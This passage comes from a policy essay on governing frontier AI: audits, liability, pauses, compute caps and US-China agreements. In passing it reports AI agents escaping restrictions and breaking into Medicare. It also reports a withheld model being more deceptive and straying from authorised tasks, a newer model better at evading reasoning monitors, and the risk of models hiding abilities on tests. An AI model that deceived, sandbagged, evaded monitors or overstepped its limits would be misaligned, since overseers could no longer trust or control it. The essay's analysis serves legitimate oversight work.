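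Auditors can't tell from logs whether managers ignored a warning, so they also have to talk to employees in private. Employees will be less willing to talk after October's dismissals at OpenAI, whatever the company's reasons were.

Auditors need good tests as well as access. In an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) lists audits among the parts of OpenAI's federal plan that still lack a method. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

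### Who pays and who can publish

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

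A government could copy this by charging developers a fee and assigning auditors from an approved list. It would be harder than in Gujarat, because misalignment is harder to measure than smoke and few people are qualified to do the audits. Many of those people have worked for the developers or might want to.

The auditor's right to publish matters as much as its pay. A company may have good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as a security flaw it hasn't fixed, but it can use the same power to hide embarrassing ones. One compromise is to let the company redact facts but let the auditor disclose that there were redactions. METR was free to do this in its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

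This tells readers how much they are missing, but they still can't check the conclusion. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different expert might have reached a different view. Sending the full report to a regulator as well would help, because the worry about competitors doesn't apply to regulators.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page document:

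- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other people's systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord organises risk controls much as banks do, and the design is sensible in principle. It also covers training and internal use, which rules about public release miss. However, it creates no legal requirements and carries no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, though, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

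The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The board committee has the softest deadline, as the White House said the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

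Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its December promise by signing a contract with a firm that sees very little, and would not be fined if it signed none. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation two weeks before the accord, a coalition made a similar complaint about earlier voluntary commitments, which "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

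The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would require third-party audits and impose civil penalties (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *US Federal*). Congress has not passed it.

### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both went further than the accord required. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, but Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than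 METR and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, and each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's terms look better for discovering something nobody thought to ask about, because an evaluator with an employee's access can follow a lead from one team to another, while an assessor with a fixed scope may have to stop. OpenAI chose four organisations that use different methods, so one may notice what another misses. METR is on both lists, which lets it compare the two companies but also makes much of the outside scrutiny depend on one small nonprofit.

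#### What the October review could check

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report took place before these terms applied. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They could check whether its conclusions followed from its evidence and read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

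The reviewers could not check the evidence against logs, interviews or new experiments. If the internal report left out an incident, they had no way to find it. Their agreement that the risk was low therefore depends on Anthropic having described its own systems accurately. METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments and did not change its conclusions.

METR's access has varied from one review to the next, and in each case the company under review decided how much to share. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. When METR (2026) reviewed the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it saw passages missing from the public version and could add its own measurements of the model's abilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)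 covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its November review, METR had extensive non-public data.

#### Whether METR is independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

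Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of the criticism by giving the company no veto. METR's October review was also quite harsh about Anthropic's report, even though the company could still have blocked the review then. The point about authority still holds. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't remove them. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally, but they use its equipment and offices. A law could fix the most serious weakness by giving auditors a right of access.

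### Negligence, strict liability and a duty of care

Legal liability makes a company that causes harm pay the victims afterwards. The threat of paying should make companies more careful beforehand. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which knows its own models better than anyone else does, rather than to officials.

How much the threat matters depends on the legal rule. Suppose the configuration error that connected Anthropic's hacking tests to the open internet had led to a model shutting down a hospital's computers.

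Under negligence, the hospital has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. The developer can defend itself by showing that its checks were as good as could be expected. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, uses this standard for the design of AI products.

Under strict liability, a victim only has to prove that the model caused the damage, and the developer has to pay however careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would extend it to catastrophic harm from frontier models. According to the institute's summary (2026), victims could bring class actions for up to six years after discovering an injury, and developers couldn't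 use contracts to make other companies cover their losses.

A duty of care is the obligation to take reasonable precautions. Negligence law already includes it, but a statute can also let the government enforce it before anyone is hurt. Senate negotiators discussed such a statute in September. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps. In the example, an official could have asked how the company kept its tests off the internet. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes the aim as making companies responsible for designing safe products.

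Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued for strict liability in a 2024 commentary for LawAI. He wants developers to ask what would make their systems safe, "not just what boxes they have to check" to satisfy a regulator. To the objection that this would inhibit innovation, he replies that developers would pay only for harm they cause, so a system that does more good than harm should still be worth building. But developers don't receive all the benefits their systems create. If a model's users gain $10 billion, its developer earns $1 billion and the model causes $2 billion of harm, society is better off with the model, but a developer that has to pay for all the harm would not build it.

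#### What the SAFE AI Act would add

The SAFE AI Act would subject developers to civil penalties and make them liable to third parties. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. The government could collect these penalties even if nobody had been hurt. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill's liability to third parties. This liability matters most for victims like Hugging Face, which never agreed to OpenAI's terms of service and had no chance to negotiate protection.

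In October, Representative Trahan published a separate liability draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by AI agents (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). None of these proposals is law, so in most American cases victims have to rely on ordinary state rules on negligence and defective products.

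### Why the threat of paying is too small

Liability gives a company too little reason to avoid a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm, about two thirds of what the US economy produces in a year. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the developer's expected loss from liability is at most $10 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

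Society's expected loss: 1% × $20 trillion = $200 billion

The developer's largest expected payment: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The developer's expected payment is at most a twentieth of the damage it expects to cause. If an $8 billion safety programme halved the risk, it would save society $100 billion on average, far more than it costs. But under strict liability, the programme would only reduce the developer's expected payment from $10 billion to $5 billion. Shareholders who cared only about money would refuse to spend $8 billion to save $5 billion.

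Negligence can work better here, even though it is the milder rule. If a court would treat the programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The developer then has a reason to spend the $8 billion, because doing so saves it the whole $10 billion. But this only works if the court can identify the right precaution, and the developer has no reason to take precautions that the court wouldn't know to ask about. If the programme cost $20 billion, neither rule would be enough to make the developer adopt it, although society would still gain five times what it cost.

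The gap is wider for small companies. A start-up worth $1 billion that ran the same risk would expect to pay at most $10 million.

### Insurance, near misses and a shared fund

One remedy is compulsory insurance. Drivers in most countries must carry it because many couldn't pay for a serious accident themselves. An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents also has a reason to inspect the developer, set conditions and charge more for risky behaviour. It would want much the same access as an auditor.

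Insurance could work well for a start-up that might cause a $10 billion blackout, but it does much less in the larger example. If the developer had to buy $100 billion of cover on top of its own assets, a fair premium would be about $1 billion, which would raise its expected cost from $10 billion to $11 billion. Nobody could sell the developer $20 trillion of cover, because all the world's reinsurers together have less than $1 trillion in capital. Insurers would also struggle to set the premium because, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds.

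Weil's argument suggests a different remedy, charging developers extra for near misses. He wants them to face consequences for a limited harm if it happened in a way that made a catastrophe reasonably likely. In the example, ordinary liability leaves $190 billion of expected harm unpaid. If the developer would have ten near misses on average over the same period, charging $19 billion for each would cover the difference. If it had only a 10% chance of a single near miss, the charge would have to be $1.9 trillion, more than the company is worth.

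American courts could not easily award such sums. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. As far as is known, the Medicare breach did little damage, so even nine times the compensation would hardly affect OpenAI. A jury would also have to decide how close a harmless incident came to disaster, a question on which experts disagree. Large damages would also encourage companies to hide near misses, unless the law reduced the damages for those that report quickly.

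A shared fund would be modeled on nuclear power. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, each reactor's owner buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about the rest. Because each owner helps pay for the others' accidents, it has a reason to want them to be careful.

If six AI companies worth $1 trillion each pledged everything they had, the fund could pay at most $6 trillion of the $20 trillion. The company at fault would still lose no more than its own $1 trillion. The other five would have a strong interest in its safety, but they are its competitors, and inspecting its work would expose its secrets to them. A disaster would also probably lower the share prices of all six companies when the fund needed the money. The nuclear scheme limits what the industry has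 to pay, and a similar limit for AI would make the original problem worse.

### Causation and the loss of the courts

Even a rich defendant pays only if victims can prove that it caused the harm. Suppose a group blacks out a city with help from two commercial models and an open-weight model that the group has retrained. Each developer can argue that the attack would have happened without its model, or that the attackers alone are to blame. If investigators never find the attackers, nobody may know which models they used.

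Strict liability doesn't solve this, because plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, even though they wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Developers also control most of the evidence. According to a companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), they have almost exclusive access to design choices, training data and test results, and they often use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that buy their models. A legislature could require developers to keep logs and let courts presume causation when the logs are missing. It would have to weigh this against users' privacy, since logs detailed enough for a trial would also record what millions of innocent people asked. Logs wouldn't help with an open-weight model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

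A company would pay no damages for human extinction because nobody would be left to sue, and someone who used AI to seize power could dismiss the judges. No rule of evidence would help in either case. Liability can reduce these risks only indirectly, if the same carelessness causes smaller accidents first and the victims can win in court.

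## Limits on the pace of AI development

Audits and liability give a developer reasons to be careful, but they let it build more capable models as fast as it likes. A government can also slow that work down or stop it. The proposals for doing so fall into five groups:

- A temporary pause stops some kinds of development for a fixed period, or until something else happens, such as a regulator opening its doors.
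- A conditional halt applies only if tests or incidents show that a model is dangerous.
- An input cap limits what goes into development, usually training compute or data centres.
- A limit on automated AI research restricts how much of the work of building better AI developers may hand over to AI.
- A ban on superintelligence forbids anyone to build AI far more capable than people, either permanently or until certain conditions hold.

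A conditional halt depends on safety tests, which are unreliable. A government could impose a pause or a cap without them, because neither requires anyone to judge a particular model.

### Calls to stop, from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Bengio signed the letter, but no leading developer paused. The letter's fixed threshold also went out of date quickly, as many small models now outperform the original GPT-4.

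The institute's next statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. It did not call for limits on existing systems. Bengio and Hinton both signed. Since experts still disagree about how hard alignment is, a ban that depends on scientific consensus could last for decades.

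Senator Bernie Sanders has turned these appeals into bills. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the first in March 2026. The bill, whose text his office published as *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes both statements. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. This would limit the inputs to AI development, but fairly loosely, because developers could keep training on the chips they already have.

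In August Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to stop building machines that people cannot control. He said he would introduce legislation if they didn't act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written rules and procedures for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution.

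The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual, to include any AI that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current frontier models arguably do this already. A court might therefore decide that the ban covers models on sale today, in which case the agency would have to supervise their destruction. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can test for this ability directly.

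The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their promises. Its *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as saying they would stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. But the companies promised to halt only under that condition, whereas the bill's pause would begin regardless of test results. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally.

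*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but they have not united behind a ban, and President Trump could veto one.

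### The lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, which Congress has not done. Their evidence includes cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

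The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful. No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared the next day.

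The plaintiffs face at least two legal obstacles. First, this law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court made this requirement easier to meet in 2023, when it let a doctors' association count staff time spent opposing an insurer's policy. The second obstacle is probably larger. California judges can decline such a case if deciding it would require them to set complex economic policy, as a freeze on frontier AI seems to. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies named in the suit, so a competitor could continue.

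### Conditional halts and GPT-6.1 Astra

A halt that depends on evidence has more support in Congress. The "kill switch" bill introduced in July has one Democratic and one Republican sponsor, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). It would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give a similar emergency power to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The SAFE AI Act would allow a halt only if a model posed what Rep. Sara Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger", according to her office.

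OpenAI has already carried out a narrower voluntary halt. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

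This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of a bad test result, even with strong competitors. OpenAI seems to have lost little by doing so, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But it stopped only the release, not development, and it chose both the tests and the standard. A law requiring a halt would have to specify what happens to the failed model, which the company may still be using internally.

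It is also hard to know how much the delay improved safety. GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). However, the newer model's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that it showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a halt ends when a model passes a test, the developer has an incentive to train the model until it passes, which can make it better at passing without making it safer.

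### Why input caps leak

A cap on training compute avoids this problem, because a regulator can count chips and hours without trusting the model's behaviour. Its weakness is that better algorithms let a developer get more from the same compute. Effective compute takes account of this. It is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old algorithms:

growth in effective compute = growth in compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

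Suppose a law lets developers double the compute of their largest training run each year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow sixfold. The Epoch AI estimate from 2024, that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, gives almost the same answer:

Algorithmic efficiency: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year

Effective compute: 2 × 2.8 ≈ 5.7 times a year

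After three years, the largest legal training run would use 8 times as much compute as at the start, but about 180 times as much effective compute. To hold effective compute constant, the government would have to cut the limit by about 65% every year, and developers would oppose each cut.

The estimate is rough. Epoch's range for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, so yearly growth under this cap could be anywhere from 3.6 to 10.6 times. The estimate is also based on models released up to 2023, before AI systems did much of the research. If AI systems now find improvements faster than people did, growth under the cap would be faster too.

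A cap on the largest training run still slows AI development even if algorithms keep improving, because without it compute would grow faster too. A limit on a company's total compute would slow development more, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which require chips. But companies use the same chips to serve customers, so this limit would also restrict ordinary use.

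### The pacing clause in the SAFE AI Act

The December draft of the SAFE AI Act combines several of these measures. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill that directly addresses the pace of development and recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI, the federal testing body, make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

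The idea has some support in the industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for "pacing the frontier". As worded, though, the clause has the company specify the bounds, so its effect would depend on whether CAISI could reject bounds that are too loose. California's law already shows that rules companies write for themselves can require very little.

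#### Bounds on capability

A limit on capability would avoid the loophole because it applies to what a model can do, however the developer achieved it. For example, CAISI could allow the length of hacking tasks that a company's models can complete to double only once a year. At the rate AISI estimated in February, one doubling every 4.7 months, a developer would reach the limit before the end of May and have to wait until January.

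A developer can only measure how capable a model is after at least partly training it, so it would have to test the model during training and stop near the limit. The developer could still pass the limit if the model improved suddenly or hid an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests. Someone would also have to choose which abilities to count. A limit on hacking ability would not restrict abilities in biology, and a limit on the average score across many tests could block a harmless improvement in translation.

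#### Human oversight of AI research

Requiring human oversight could slow progress more directly, because AI already does much of the work. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the code its staff contributed in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Code is only part of research, and in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, so the exact figure may be inaccurate, but the rise is large.

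A simple model shows why the remaining human share matters. Suppose AI does a share a of the work and takes no time at all, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then speeds up by at most

1 / (1 − a)

If AI does 26% of research work, research is at most about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it could be 10 times as fast, and at 99% it could be 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes when people hand over the last few tasks. A rule that required people to do a tenth of the work would limit the speed-up to tenfold, however good the AI became. Other constraints, such as waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips, would also slow research in practice.

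For this reason, Hashim and colleagues think the oversight clause would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But the limit only works if people keep taking time over their share of the work. According to Anthropic's filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who spent eight hours reviewing code would have less than 11 minutes for each batch that took a day to write in 2024. A company could therefore have someone approve every change and still have very little oversight. CAISI would need to specify which decisions a person must understand, such as changes to a model's training goals or to the software that monitors it.

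Measurement is a problem here too. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that, under OpenAI's federal plan, CAISI would develop the missing tests for recursive self-improvement with the companies it measures. The institute compares the lack of clear terms to the same problem in a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

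A government could start by finding out how much of AI development is automated. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation to require companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic shows why disclosure would help. A disclosure rule wouldn't slow development, but CAISI could hardly set a sensible level of human oversight without the information. The rule could also take effect well before the 18 months that most of SAFE's measures would take.

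### The case for slowing down

The main reason to slow AI development is to give safety research and government institutions more time. If progress were half as fast as AISI estimated, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow less than 4-fold during SAFE's 18-month delay, instead of about 14-fold. The new regulator would still be behind, but its first standards would be much more likely to fit the models it had to regulate.

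Companies also struggle to supervise the systems they already have. Sanders's office points out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped their restrictions in July. A slower pace would let a company build monitoring for one generation of agents before using the next.

Extra time only helps if people use it, and some researchers doubt that they could do much with a pause, because they can't study the flaws of a model that doesn't exist yet. This objection seemed stronger in 2023. By late 2026, AISI's accident had given researchers a real attack to examine, and OpenAI had a model too deceptive to release. Safety researchers would have plenty to study during a pause if the companies gave them access.

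The AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held this view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. A poll commissioned by *Transformer* found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

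None of this shows how many people would accept a particular law. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose prison sentences for researchers, or a pause that China doesn't join. Sanders also calls the November votes on data centres "an unmistakable message", because voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict them. But those votes are weaker evidence than the polls about AI itself. People object to data centres for local reasons, and in a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment.

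### Objections and replies

#### A jump when the pause ends

Improvements in compute and algorithms could accumulate during a pause on large training runs. Suppose the pause lasts two years, while chip factories double the available compute each year and algorithms improve at Epoch's estimated rate. The first training run afterwards could use 4 times as much compute with algorithms 8 times as efficient, giving it 32 times the effective compute of the last run before the pause. Society would face this increase all at once, without the intermediate models that might have revealed problems at a smaller scale.

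Supporters of a pause can answer that a regulator could lift it in stages, approving each larger model only after studying the previous one. The calculation also probably overstates the jump, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, and a ban on large experiments would slow the search for better algorithms. Still, the objection is a good reason to prefer a steady limit to a sudden stop with a fixed end date. It applies most strongly to the 2023 letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months and didn't specify how development should resume.

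#### Delayed benefits

Slower development would also delay new medicines and other useful products. How much is lost depends on what the rule stops. A pause on new frontier models would leave existing ones in use, and most organisations haven't finished adapting to those. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the economy absorbs AI over decades, a year without a better model might have little effect on most businesses. Scientific research would lose more, because researchers can use a new ability as soon as it appears. The Sanders bill would cause greater losses than a pause if its wide definition of superintelligence led to the removal of models people already rely on.

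#### Enforcement

A very large training run is hard to hide because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity. A better algorithm, which may be only a few lines of code, is much harder to detect, as is an AI agent that designs experiments inside a company's own network. Limits on automated research would therefore depend heavily on inspectors with access to internal records and on employees willing to report violations.

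#### Other developers and countries

If only the most careful developers slow down, less careful ones catch up. A law that covers every developer in a country prevents this domestically, unlike voluntary promises or the nonprofits' lawsuit, but it doesn't stop developers abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a six-month pause in the United States alone could eliminate that lead.

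Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would require cooperation with China. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), he argues that a superintelligent system that escaped human control would be a problem for all of humanity, wherever it was built. He compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev, and his bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements and use export controls. But the bill's domestic pause would not wait for those agreements, so the United States would give up some of its lead before it knew whether China would stop.

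A modest slowdown carries less of this risk than a full stop. Rules that kept people involved in AI research, or halted a model after a serious failure, might delay a leading company by weeks or months, as OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra did. A permanent ban on superintelligence needs every country that could build it to comply, because a single violation could defeat the ban's purpose.

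## International agreements between states

Rules much weaker than a ban also depend on what other countries do. Australia, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested or supervised the agent that broke into Medicare. President Trump's main reason for opposing stronger US rules is fear of falling behind China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

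An agreement between states would have to define its restrictions and include every state that could build the restricted systems. Members would need a way to detect cheating before it succeeds and a reason to stay in the agreement. The difficulty of meeting these requirements depends on what each government would do if it knew the others were complying.

### Racing and restraint as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to build the most capable AI and holding back. In this invented example, each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, and higher numbers are better.

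| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| **US races** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether China shows restraint (10 instead of 6) or races (4 instead of 2). China reasons the same way, so both race and get 4, although both would prefer the 6 they would get from mutual restraint.

The table leaves out loss of control. Suppose that a single racer causes a catastrophe with probability p, that two racers cause one with the somewhat higher probability q, and that a catastrophe costs each country 100, whoever caused it. Each payoff then falls by 100 times the probability of catastrophe. If both governments believe that p is 5% and q is 6%, the payoffs become:

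| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −3 | −2, −2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each government now prefers restraint if the other restrains (6 instead of 5). But each still races if it expects the other to race, because restraining alone would leave it facing most of the danger and losing the competition. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and expectations determine which one happens.

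With these numbers, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once p exceeds 4%, since 10 − 100p is then less than 6. If the risks were much higher, with p at 10% and q at 15%, a government would restrain even against a racing rival, because joining the race would leave it with −11 instead of −8. Its choice then depends on how much danger its own racing adds, so a government that thinks its rival will probably destroy the world anyway has little reason to hold back.

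Both governments have to believe in the danger, however. If American officials think p is only 1%, racing against a restrained China is worth 9 to them, so they race. Chinese officials who believe p is 5% can predict this, so they race too. One sceptical government is enough to prevent restraint, so shared evidence about loss of control is useful to diplomats as well as engineers.

Verification has to achieve more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government gains 4 by cheating on a partner that complies, so it will comply only if it expects cheating to be detected and punished. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be worth more than 8. In the assurance game, a government that trusts its partner has no reason to cheat, so it only needs enough confidence that the partner is restraining itself. With the payoffs in the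 second table, it must be more than 50% confident. If p were 8% and q were 9%, that threshold would be only 20%, and fairly crude inspections might provide that much confidence. But neither government can be sure which game the other thinks it is playing, so a careful negotiator would probably still want penalties.

In many prisoner's dilemmas, such as trade disputes, countries cooperate because if they cheat now, they will lose the other side's cooperation later. This incentive is weaker if leaders believe that the winner of an AI race would never need the loser's cooperation again. Trump has repeatedly said that whichever country leads in AI "wins".

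### Existing instruments

The weakest commitments come from summits. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed, which was probably easier because the declaration imposed no obligations. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit. The summits have still been useful, since Bletchley led to the *International AI Safety Report* and the companies' Seoul promise resembles what California now requires by law.

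The UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies in August 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts summarises the evidence on AI every year without recommending policies, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss AI. Neither body can impose restrictions, and their mandate excludes military AI. The United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026. The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind states, but the United States and China can each veto them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council on AI risks in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

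The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is formally the strongest instrument, because its obligations bind the states that ratify it. It opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, but China was not. The convention requires members to assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights and democracy. It exempts national security, lets each state choose how to apply the rules to private companies, and relies on members' reports to one another. It has no compute threshold and no inspectors, so a state could comply fully while its companies raced to build more powerful AI.

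### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

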